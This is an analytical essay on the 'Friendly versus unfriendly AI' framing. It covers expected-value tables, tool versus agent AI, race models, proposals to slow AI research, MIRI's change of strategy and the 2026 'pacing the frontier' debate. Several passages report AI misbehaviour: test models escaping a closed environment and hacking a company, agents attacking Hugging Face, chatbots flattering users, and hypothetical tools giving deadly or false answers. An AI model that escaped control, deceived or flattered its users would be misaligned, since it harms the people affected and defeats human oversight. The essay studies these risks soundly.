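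Some futures have no obvious place in a two-way division between friendly and unfriendly AI. One commenter gave the example of the Kzinti, a fictional alien species whose ideal world includes rigid hierarchies and duels to the death, but also exploration and technology. Most people would find a Kzinti future repugnant in some ways, but not as empty as a universe of paperclips. Someone else pointed out that humans differ among themselves, so even a future that preserved human morality could horrify some of them.

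### Giving marks for outcomes in between

The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. Let 1 stand for the best future that people could realistically hope for, and 0 for one with nothing of value in it. Someone who recognises only these two outcomes, and gives them chances of 20 and 80 per cent, gets an expected value of 0.2. Someone else allows for outcomes in between:

| Value of the outcome | Chance | Contribution to expected value |
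|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 0 | 30% | 0.00 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **0.40** |

The graded forecast has half the chance of a perfect outcome but twice the expected value. Its higher expected value depends partly on the numbers chosen, and less generous ones would reverse the result. Even with less optimistic numbers, the second forecaster would have trouble answering the question "How likely is an unfriendly AI?" In this example, the answer is 90 per cent if only a perfect outcome counts as Friendly, 60 per cent if 0.7 is good enough, and 30 per cent if anything above 0 will do. The forecaster's beliefs are the same in all three cases. Two people who answer 90 and 30 per cent may therefore expect the same future and differ only in what they count as Friendly.

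The line also affects how much a safety measure seems to be worth, because rounding outcomes to 0 or 1 can hide a gain or exaggerate it. Suppose a measure turns a third of the worthless outcomes in the table into outcomes worth 0.3. The expected value rises from 0.40 to 0.43, but a person who counts only perfect outcomes as Friendly sees no gain, since the chance of a Friendly AI is still 10 per cent. Now suppose a different measure raises every 0.3 outcome in the table to 0.7, which adds 0.12 to the expected value. The strict person still sees no gain, while a person who draws the line at 0.7 sees the chance of Friendliness rise from 40 to 70 per cent and may overrate the measure.

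If Yudkowsky is right about fragility, though, the strict person isn't making a mistake. The middle rows of the table would be nearly empty, because an AI with slightly wrong values would end up close to 0 once it had enough power. One commenter in the LessWrong thread accepted that relentlessly optimising a slightly wrong goal would give a dull universe, but thought this required a single AI with an overwhelming advantage over everything else. Several competing systems might never push any one goal that far. So whether the two-way division is a fair simplification depends on what human values are like and how power is likely to be distributed.

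### Goertzel and the missing probability

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (October 2010), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had held the title of director of research at the institute, attacked the belief that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He called this belief the "Scary Idea" and complained that he could not find a clear argument for it anywhere and had to assemble one himself.

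His reconstruction, in the copy on the website of IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, has four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon diverge from them.
- Once an AGI reaches a certain level it is fairly likely to improve itself explosively, and humans could do little to stop it.
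- Unless it began with a provably Friendly design, the result would probably not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, though he suspected that great intelligence might bring some sense of connection with other beings. He doubted the other claims. He thought human values were robust because they have changed greatly over history and take many forms today. He considered an explosive takeoff possible but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human. He had no strong sense of how often an AGI that seemed friendly, but had not been proven friendly, would turn out well. Showing that something frightening is possible, he wrote, is very different from showing that it is likely.

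*Value is Fragile* contains a reply to Goertzel's point about history. When people abandon an old moral rule, they do so because they judge the new one better by some other standard, which is also in human brains. Human values have survived centuries of change, which shows that humans can revise their values without losing them. This is much weaker evidence about a machine that never had that standard. Goertzel might answer that an AGI could acquire the standard by living among people, which is how he expected to teach one. Nobody had built such a machine, so there were no results to support either position.

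Goertzel's stronger complaint was that the division hides differences in probability. He doubted that any practical system could be "Provably Friendly", because a proof would depend on assumptions about physics that might be wrong and on a precise definition of a vague human idea. If every system without a proof counts as unfriendly, that category will contain systems with a 1 per cent chance of disaster alongside systems with a 99 per cent chance. After he wrote about his own AGI project, several commenters told him that building an AGI without a proof was essentially the same as killing everyone. He replied, at least partly as a joke, that people who refused to build beneficial AGI were killing his grandmother, because such a machine could help to cure diseases. His reply treated a possible benefit as certain, much as his critics treated a possible disaster as certain.

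Caplan found a similar gap in 2016. He called the fact that AIs are not "automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or species is. The argument needed the claim that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He accepted that claim, mainly because he expected governments to build such AIs on purpose. Yudkowsky agreed in the comments that a bare "possibility" means nothing and that only probabilities matter. Another commenter thought Caplan had overlooked programming errors, which can make software destructive without anyone intending it. That is a good reason to take accidents seriously, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

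### Tools, and other things that are neither

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012 for assuming that an advanced AI would have goals at all. LessWrong reposted this part of his critique as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes for distance and traffic and shows the best one. The user can ignore that route, and the program has no reason to trick anyone.

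Karnofsky distinguished between two kinds of AI, tools and agents. Both calculate which action would best achieve some measure, given the available data. A tool then explains the calculation to the user, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so he thought they could build a general AI that stopped after the explanation. Such an AI "is not Unfriendly or Friendly", because it doesn't want anything. It might misread a question and give a bad answer, but it would have no motive to deceive. He thought it could even help people work out how to build a safe agent.

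Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the word "tool" hides most of the difficulty. A general planner can't check every possible action, so it must search selectively, and the plan it finds depends on how it searches. People may also be unable to check the plan from the AI's explanation. If it proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, for example, they may be unable to verify that the protein will fold as predicted. The programmers also have to decide what makes an answer good. If they reward accurate predictions, the AI might tell a patient looking for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease that death is certain and near. The prediction would come true if the patient responded by committing suicide, which would also end the disease at no cost. If they reward good results instead, the AI might say something false because believing it would help the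 patient.

Commenters added that people would turn tools into agents anyway, because a car that drives itself is more useful than one that prints directions. Karnofsky had anticipated this objection and thought that somebody who released an agent to gain power would be ignoring ordinary caution, and so would probably ignore any theory of Friendliness too.

Karnofsky was right that his tool belongs in neither category, but that doesn't make it safe. A machine with no ambitions could still cause the harm in the suicide example if its measure of success were badly chosen and a person acted on its answer. Yudkowsky's examples don't show how often a careful team would make such mistakes, or whether a person reviewing each plan would catch them. A tool that people could test on many small questions might well be less dangerous than an agent, as Karnofsky thought.

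Yudkowsky's glossary entry helps to explain why the two terms left no room for tools. He concedes there that a rock and a short-sighted genie are neither Friendly nor unfriendly, and notes that "Friendly AI" suggests a machine with considerable independence that can recognise large strategic consequences for itself, because that was the scenario he originally had in mind. A defender of the terms can say that they cover every system able to decide humanity's future by itself, which rocks and genies cannot do. This is a fair reply about rocks, but a weaker one about a collection of limited systems that together run an economy, none of which pursues a long-term plan. Such a collection could have very good or very bad effects, and an estimate that covered only independent superintelligences would leave those effects out.

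### When a near miss is worse than a failure

A game developer argued on LessWrong in 2012 that trying to build a Friendly AI might be more dangerous than not trying. *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]* describes an AI that truly loves humanity but concludes that people are like an old, sick dog that needs putting down, so it releases a virus that makes them blissfully happy until they die. Another AI in the post cuts people's brains apart to satisfy the slightly different desires of each half. An AI with no interest in humans would have no reason to do either.

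The developer compares the designs close to a Friendly AI to a minefield. An AI's values can be wrong in many separate respects, and the developer mentions the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. A circle fills about 79 per cent of the square that encloses it, a sphere fills about 52 per cent of its cube, and a ten-dimensional ball fills only about 0.25 per cent of its ten-dimensional cube. The geometry illustrates how a design can be close to right in every respect and still miss, but it doesn't show that the misses are worse than death.

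If some futures are worse than an empty one, raising the chance of a Friendly AI can lower the expected value of the future. *Value is Fragile* describes failures that are mostly dull and pointless, with a value near 0. The developer has in mind failures below 0. Suppose a project moves 5 percentage points of probability from outcomes worth 0 to outcomes worth 1, and another 5 points from outcomes worth 0 to outcomes worth −2. Someone who considered only the chance of a Friendly AI would call this an improvement, but the expected value falls by 0.05.

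The developer also doubted that an AI built without any attempt at friendliness would kill everyone. Evolution had no trace of friendliness, yet it produced humans, who protect some endangered species at a small cost to themselves. This is weak evidence, because it is a single example and humans have also driven many species to extinction. A commenter replied that people are not competent enough to get close to a Friendly AI, so they are far more likely to build a machine that simply kills them. If that is right, near misses are a small part of the danger, but their share could grow as researchers improved, because more skill would make both success and near misses more common. A project that took this seriously would have to consider what its most likely mistakes would do, as well as how to avoid them.

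### Forecasts with two peaks

More recent writers have objected to the same habit in forecasts that no longer use the word "Friendly". *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution*, an undated essay, describes the standard LessWrong story, in which a very powerful AI arrives and either kills everyone or brings something close to utopia. A graph of how much value the future might contain would then have one peak near 0 per cent and another near 100. People could describe their views with only two numbers, the probability of doom and the time until the AI arrives. The essay presents this as a simplified version of what circulates in the community, not as any particular person's opinion.

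The essayist's own graph spreads across the middle, between friendly and unfriendly AI. One reason is that weaker AIs may gradually change the world and make it more resilient before any system could permanently disempower humanity. Another is that abilities may develop unevenly, so an AI could surpass every human mathematician without being superhuman at much else. The essayist also expects that people could trade with AIs. They also think alignment may be fairly easy and humanity may still decline to pursue anything as ambitious as Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal. The future would then look more like the present, a compromise among many parties.

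The essayist calls these reasons for a spread a quick list and does not try to show how likely each one is. Some are also stronger than others. Uneven abilities would delay a takeover only while AIs lacked abilities that a takeover required. Gradual progress would give people time to correct mistakes, although they could waste it. Easy alignment with modest aims leads most directly to the middle of the graph, because it describes AIs that do roughly what some people want in a world that remains unfair and quarrelsome.

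Developers train today's chatbots to be helpful, honest and harmless. The chatbots usually give useful answers and refuse many dangerous requests, but they also make things up and flatter their users. None is a superintelligence, so strictly speaking they are neither Friendly nor unfriendly. They still show that training can instil some of the behaviour people want without instilling all of it, which no one would have expected from picturing AIs as minds drawn at random.

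People who expect intermediate outcomes can take the mostly decent behavior of current systems as a sign that stronger systems will also be mostly decent. People who think value is fragile can answer that nobody has seen what these partly learned habits lead to in a far more powerful machine. A chatbot that flatters its user does limited harm while the user can ask somebody else, but the same habit could do much more harm in a system that advises a government or acts without waiting for approval. Both groups would learn something from whether the faults become rarer as systems grow more capable, or only harder to notice.

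## How the framing affects urgency and the choice of remedy

People who divide superintelligences into Friendly and unfriendly ones, and who expect somebody to build one eventually, tend to see the problem as a race. The first superintelligence may be powerful enough to stop anyone from building another, so a Friendly AI is only useful if it comes first. Its builders therefore can't choose their own deadline. They also have the harder task, as Yudkowsky argued in 2004.

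### A deadline set by other people

A simple model shows how much depends on the competition. Suppose that the waits for a Friendly and an unfriendly AI are independent and follow exponential distributions, which means that the chance of an arrival in the next year stays the same however long people have already waited. If the average wait is 40 years for a Friendly AI and 20 years for an unfriendly one, they arrive at rates of 1/40 and 1/20 per year. The chance that the Friendly AI comes first is its share of the combined rate:

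(1/40) ÷ (1/40 + 1/20) = 1/3

If cheaper computers halve the average wait for an unfriendly AI, the Friendly project's chance falls to 1/5. If something doubles that wait, the chance rises to 1/2. The Friendly project works equally well in all three cases. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people who think this way worry so much about what the rest of the field is doing.

Most research would help both sides. If a discovery halves both waits, from 20 years to 10 for unfriendly AI and from 40 to 20 for Friendly AI, the Friendly project's chance of finishing first stays at 1/3, but the first superintelligence arrives after about 7 years on average instead of 13. If the discovery instead cuts the Friendly wait only to 30 years, that chance falls to 1/4, even though the Friendly project is closer to finishing than before.

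A constant yearly chance of success is unrealistic, because research builds on earlier research. Suppose the Friendly project needs ten years of preparation before it can succeed, and then takes another 30 years on average. Its average wait is still 40 years, but its chance of winning drops from 33 to 24 per cent, because an unfriendly AI may arrive during the preparation. Halving the average wait for unfriendly AI reduces that chance to 9 per cent, and doubling it raises the chance to 45 per cent. So the longer the preparation takes, the more the Friendly project gains when its competitors slow down.

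### Wei Dai on progress that looks harmless

Wei Dai used this reasoning to criticize ordinary AI research in *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* in April 2012. He opened with Stuart Armstrong's parody of the typical AI researcher, who finds the arguments about superintelligence fascinating, thinks the government should fund work on them, and continues his own research because he believes it has no chance of producing a superintelligence.

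Dai had just written another post against the phrase "AI risk", which he thought encouraged this attitude by reminding people of physics catastrophes and astronomical disasters. The word "risk" suggests a small chance that something bad will happen suddenly, so researchers could excuse any work that was unlikely to destroy the Earth straight away. Dai stated the problem as how to build or become a superintelligence that shares human values. Since that seemed very difficult, he considered progress harmful if it left less time to solve the problem without helping to solve it. He wrote that "slow steady progress towards losing the future is just as worrisome".

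In the original race, suppose one researcher's work shortens the wait for an unfriendly AI from 20 years to 19.9. The chance that a Friendly AI comes first falls from 33.3 to 33.2 per cent, a change too small to notice. A hundred contributions of that size would halve the wait and lower the chance to 20 per cent, even though each researcher could truthfully say that their own work would not by itself destroy the world.

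Dai also thought the usual way of stating the problem drew people into debates that mattered less than they seemed to, such as whether an intelligence explosion is possible, whether a superintelligence's goal could be anything at all, and how certain it was that a non-Friendly one would destroy civilisation. To dismiss his version, he wrote, someone would have to argue that even a modest superintelligence is impossible, that the future will be close to the best possible if everyone gets on with their own research, or that people don't care much about the distant future.

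One commenter called this a false dilemma, because superintelligence might be possible but slow to arrive, or people might first make themselves more intelligent. Dai answered that he had not meant his list to be complete, and that he would ask those who expected people to become more intelligent first how to do that safely. Another commenter pointed out that Dai's version persuades only those who think that a good future isn't good enough if a better one is available, and that the default future is much worse than the best one. The argument no longer depends on I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, but someone who would settle for a mediocre future has less reason to accept the argument than someone who fears extinction.

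Commenters had more trouble with what Dai wanted people to do. One asked whether "AI progress" included statistics, machine learning, theoretical work, self-driving cars and speech recognition, and where Dai would draw a line that others could recognise and defend. Dai admitted there didn't seem to be a natural line. His argument also applied to computer hardware, so AI researchers could reasonably ask why he was singling them out, and he was "not sure what to do about this". In the race model, the right line separates work that helps the unfriendly side more from work that helps the Friendly side more, but researchers often cannot tell beforehand which kind they are doing.

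Another commenter asked what a typical researcher should do after accepting the argument. It would be absurd to expect most of them to leave the field. They could switch to safer topics, but the field rewards impressive demonstrations, and people who avoid them end up in less prestigious jobs where they influence fewer of the best students. Dai replied with a list of remedies:

- persuade more AI researchers to lend credibility to the argument against AI progress
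- convince the most promising ones to take up other careers
- hire some of them to carry on in secret
- take the argument to funding agencies and policy makers
- publicise it so that the most promising people never enter the field

The commenter replied that none of this gave a persuaded researcher "a line of retreat", meaning a way to act on the new belief using their existing skills and without ruining their career. Dai agreed that this was a hard problem. Without a line of retreat, a researcher has a strong motive to reject the argument, however good it is.

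Someone else estimated that asking people to give up the technology would have almost no effect, especially if the institute's pitch was that everybody else should stop "AND LET US DEVELOP IT". The commenter thought this would look completely hypocritical, and suggested that the institute might improve its image by splitting cosmetically into a team of activists and a team of developers. The plan to hire people in secret made this worse, since outsiders would be even less able to catch mistakes. Dai explained that he did not expect a few people in a basement to build a superintelligence. He wanted to keep dangerous results out of the public domain if talented researchers refused to give up their life's work. He had himself turned down offers to co-author academic papers on his decision theory because he did not want them published. He hoped to slow AI progress but did not expect to stop it.

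A group can avoid the charge of hypocrisy by asking everyone to stop, including itself, rather than asking only its rivals to stop so that it can win. The institute was not yet willing to make that request, which would remove the contest between Friendly and unfriendly projects from the plan.

### Building first or slowing down

If the aim is to secure a Friendly AI, the obvious remedy is to build one, preferably with a small team that understands the problem better than anyone else. Slowing other developers is useful because it gives the team time. If the aim is only to avoid an unfriendly AI, slowing or stopping everyone would also work.

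The race model can include a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence. If the average wait is 40 years for a Friendly AI, 20 for an unfriendly one and 40 for the ban, the chance that the ban comes first is 25 per cent. Adding the ban lowers the chance of an unfriendly AI from 67 to 50 per cent and the chance of a Friendly AI from 33 to 25 per cent. This should please anyone who wants to avoid an unfriendly AI, but not someone who mainly wants to secure a Friendly one. If the ban stops everyone except a Friendly project, and that project eventually succeeds, the chance of a Friendly AI rises to 50 per cent and both people can support the ban. But somebody then has to enforce it indefinitely and judge correctly which project is Friendly.

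The wording does not dictate the remedy. Dai described the problem as getting a superintelligence that shares human values, and he still wanted to slow AI research. But few people took up his suggestion for years, according to Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Her *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) caricatures the history as a conversation. Some people propose to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, because otherwise AI might kill everyone. They work on it for a decade and a half, find it hard and give up. Others ask whether to try stopping the dangerous AI, and the first group replies that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and that they aren't delusional.

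Grace complains that people who worked on alignment met enormous technical difficulties with enthusiasm but treated political difficulties as a reason not to start. She writes that if they had been as easily discouraged about technical work, Yudkowsky would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up. She admits that she saw only part of a large community, and that people there did discuss parts of the idea under other names, such as "differential progress", or moving effort from riskier research to safer research.

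Her examples of restraint make the idea seem less eccentric. Biologists who worked on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own research and then agreed guidelines for it. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning, although as far as she knows no international agreement explicitly forbids it. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The strep A case shows that societies can hold back a valuable technology for decades, and how much harm this can do if their caution is mistaken.

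### When it makes sense to race

Grace also questions whether AI developers are in an arms race. She imagines two players who each own ten units of goods and can build or hold back. Building uses up one unit. In an arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In what she calls the suicide race, everyone loses everything if anybody builds. In her third game, building is equally likely to lead to the arms race outcome or the suicide race outcome, so the payoffs are the averages of those in the other two games. The table gives one player's expected gain or loss.

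| | Arms race | Suicide race | 50 per cent chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the other player builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

Whatever the other player does, a player does better to build in the arms race and to hold back in the suicide race. In the third game, the best choice is to copy the other player. If the other builds, building yields −6 rather than −10, and if the other holds back, holding back yields 0 rather than −1. With Grace's payoffs, players should always build if the chance of ruin is below 45 per cent, never build if it is above 90 per cent, and do whatever the other does if it is in between.

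Grace stresses that she made up these numbers, so the game can't determine what a government should do. The loss from human extinction, for example, would be far more than ten times the expense of developing powerful AI. A larger loss would lower the level of danger at which building stops being worthwhile, while players who cared a great deal about which of them shaped the future would accept more danger. The game still shows that "they are going to build it anyway" is not enough to justify a race, because whether racing is worthwhile also depends on how likely the winner is to survive. Grace (2023) makes the same point in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, where she argues that the winner might be the AI itself.

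Grace also built a spreadsheet in which players divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In one case, the opponent works only on capabilities, unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, and half of one player's safety work also makes the other's AI safer. The player then does best by working only on safety, even though this rules out finishing first, whereas Grace thinks most people would expect the player to race. In this model, the player is better off if the opponent wins with some safety than if the player wins with none. The division into a Friendly team and everybody else tends to hide this possibility, because it suggests that safety research helps only if the right team wins.

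Opponents of slowing down had substantial arguments. Grace summarises a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who worried that activists would mostly slow the companies and countries that listened to them, and so let reckless ones take the lead. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher she quotes, expected regulation to fail because voters, businesses and politicians like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also feared that the attempt would make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. Grace replies that many AI researchers are worried about the danger too and none want to destroy the world, so asking for caution is a way of cooperating with them. She seems right about the researchers' interests, but Byrnes was predicting their reaction, and people often resent being told to stop working.

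Yudkowsky objected that restraint would only postpone the disaster. Because graphics chips are widely available and people keep publishing better algorithms, he thought that about five other groups would be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one could. Grace thinks even a year or two could be valuable, because researchers would have more time, public opinion can change quickly, and governments that can't agree today might agree later. In the original race, a guaranteed two-year delay of unfriendly AI would raise the chance that a Friendly one comes first from 33 to about 37 per cent. That gain is small, and it depends on the Friendly project making progress during the delay.

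### MIRI changes its strategy

MIRI decided that its research was not going well enough. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, written by its new chief executive, describes the organisation's changes of direction. In 2000 its founders wanted to create smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and the institute had turned to alignment by around 2003. It later spent years building a community of people interested in existential risk, then worked on mathematical foundations, and in 2017 began a large engineering-heavy research effort. In December 2020 Soares reported that this effort had "largely failed".

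MIRI now put policy and communications ahead of research. Its main objective became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems much better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) summed up this objective as "Shut it Down". If governments would not agree to a moratorium, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

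MIRI's leaders changed their remedy more than their hopes for superintelligence. They no longer expected a small team to reach it first, but they still said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed it. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted people to use the time to enhance human intelligence, for example by running human minds on computers, so that smarter humans could solve alignment.

The new vocabulary probably did not cause this change. MIRI adopted the word "alignment" in 2014 and continued its technical research for years afterwards. The update gives other reasons for the new strategy. MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and officials and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than they expected. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME*, in which he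 called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most-read page for a week. MIRI had known that an international agreement was an option but had thought it less promising than technical work because of its obvious difficulties.

That account is evidence against the idea that the Friendly/unfriendly pair simply kept people from seeing the alternative. It isn't conclusive, because people don't always know why an option seemed hopeless to them. An organisation that exists to build Friendly AI may judge political plans more harshly than technical ones without noticing. Grace's essay supports this suspicion, but she also lists motives unrelated to the pair. Some people wanted a safe superintelligence soon enough to extend their own lives. Others were friends with AI developers, enjoyed the intellectual project, or disliked sounding like Luddites.

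One MIRI staff member disagreed with the decision, arguing in the update that research was still the organisation's strength and that stronger technical evidence would persuade government advisers and AI companies better than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum feared that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from technical work. If that commenter is right, a failed campaign for a halt would leave the world worse prepared for the race that followed.

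Yudkowsky and Soares took the new position to a general audience with their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title implies that even a good team could not win the race safely, because "anyone" includes Yudkowsky, Soares and their friends. In *The Problem*, written independently of the book, MIRI's staff give the reasoning in detail. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training rather than designing them line by line, so they have little ability to choose a system's goals or check which ones it has. They also argue that many of the problems will appear only once a system is dangerous, when a failure would leave no chance to try again. MIRI's research leadership put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively. For somebody who accepts that figure, the situation is close to Grace's suicide race, in which a rival's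 decision to build gives nobody else a reason to do so.

But the argument depends mostly on the figure, which comes from the judgement of people at one organisation. Someone who estimates the danger at 10 per cent can agree that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and still think careful developers should stay ahead of careless ones.

### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the companies developing the most capable AI models, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and the chief executive of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people could understand or control it. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to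 develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The employees who signed the letter did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz admired this in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He thought the letter gathered so many signatures because it separated preparing to act from acting, used "pacing" instead of "pause" or "shutdown", and avoided spelling out how bad things might get. His explanation, which is an example of emphasis framing, is plausible, but nobody tested another wording on the same employees. The signatories did not all want the same thing. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote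 beside his signature that the world was in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to slow it.

Events probably mattered more than the wording. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a closed environment and hacked another company (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that society might need time to "harden" against the new capabilities.

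Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says two developments over the previous months convinced him: AI was advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatically devoted collective. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-level access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access.

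Amodei thinks calls to pause in 2023 "made little sense" because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A commenter made much the same argument to Dai in 2012, saying that nobody could have designed secure online banking before the internet existed. If this is right, delay is most useful shortly before AI becomes dangerous, but people must recognise that moment when it comes and already have the means to slow down. Grace's case for delay depends less on timing, since public opinion and international politics can change in any year.

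Governments were less receptive than Amodei's competitors. Altman and Elon Musk both supported the plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk's caveat that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could only hold back what they release. President Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

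Other critics thought Amodei was asking for far too little. In November he announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) returns to an analogy Häggström had already used, in which the industry is a car travelling at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström had thought Amodei wanted to slow down to 50, but now put the figure at 85. Häggström himself wanted the car to stop. Slowing to 50 would seem reasonable to a driver who believes the edge is far away, and the word "pacing" fits that belief because it implies that the journey continues.

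### The race without the word "Friendly"

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), replies directly to the old race argument. Anthropic calls its strategy a "Race to the Top", by which he means that a successful company can show that responsible practices work, and that competition for staff and customers will push other companies to copy them. He denies that it means building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. Mowshowitz answers in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to run the Race to the Top, and that its example encourages competitors to do both.

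Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Like the Singularity Institute in its early years, he argues for continuing because he believes others will go on regardless. The competitors he has in mind are companies and governments, and his argument does not depend on calling any system Friendly or unfriendly. Changing the vocabulary therefore did not end the race. People leave it when they think that others can be persuaded to stop, or that winning would kill them too.

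In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety requires. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter, so the United States cannot gain enough time by itself. He would pause research on AI as soon as possible and try hard to reach an international deal. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race.

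Scott Alexander also supported working for a global pause, but in autumn 2026 he warned against urging companies to stop on their own. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival lies in worlds where companies keep developing AI. Alexander argues that in those worlds it helps to have people inside the companies who take alignment seriously, and a campaign telling them to resign would remove them. Mowshowitz disagrees because he thinks people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop.

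The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a more limited proposal in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. He suggests that a company could halt work on capabilities, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody else followed. This fits Grace's third game, where a player who holds back while the other builds loses ten units but one who copies the other loses six. Irving doubts that companies would find it easier to promise to pause only if others do. They would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals had really stopped, and he thinks companies rarely act on such evidence.

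## Whether the framing makes the danger seem far away

The employees and executives who called for slower AI development in 2026 thought the danger was close. When people still spoke of Friendly and unfriendly AI, it was easier to think of the danger as remote, because an unfriendly AI did not exist, might never exist, and would be quite unlike a person. If such descriptions make a danger feel further away, people who heard them may have put off dealing with it for reasons unrelated to the evidence. A well-known psychological theory suggests this could happen, but the theory did badly in its largest test.

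### Construal level theory

According to construal level theory, people think more abstractly about things that feel more distant. An event can be psychologically distant because it is far off in time or space, happens to people unlike oneself, or is unlikely to happen. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A guest thinking about it a year ahead will tend to picture well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love. The day before, the same guest will be thinking about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

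The psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope, who developed the theory, start from the idea that people directly experience only their present situation and have to imagine everything else. The further away something is, the fewer details people have to work with. Liberman and Trope think the effect also works in reverse, so that asking why someone does something, rather than how, makes the action seem further away.

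They think distance changes decisions too. In experiments they reviewed in 2008, when a guest lecture was further away, people cared more about how interesting it was and less about whether the time was convenient. Students were more confident that an experiment would confirm a theory when they expected the experiment to take place later. People were also more willing to bet on a small chance of a large prize when the bet was further in the future.

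### Hanson's near and far modes

Robin Hanson read that review in November 2008, while he and Yudkowsky were debating whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the world. He called concrete thinking about close things "near mode" and abstract thinking about distant things "far mode", although according to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry they may be two ends of a spectrum. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the post in which he applied the theory to the future.

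Hanson argued that people who think about a distant future will be too confident, rely too much on trends and theories, and neglect details and practical obstacles. They will also expect the main events to happen far away, in space for example, and in much the same way everywhere. They will expect their opponents to be untrustworthy, organised and consistent. Together, he wrote, these habits prepare people to see history as moving inevitably towards conflict with "an alien united them" that opposes their deepest values. This description closely fits an unfriendly superintelligence, although the post does not mention AI.

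Hanson acknowledged that a bias towards seeing something doesn't mean that it isn't there. But he suggested that people neglect a very different future, in which trillions of quirky creatures enjoy simple pleasures and mostly get along. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reversing the bias instead of correcting it. If people are too ready to believe in a future with nine particular features, perhaps at least one will be missing, but it doesn't follow that all of them will be. If each feature independently has a 50 per cent chance of being present, there are 512 equally likely combinations, of which one has all nine features, one has none, and the other 510 have some but not all.

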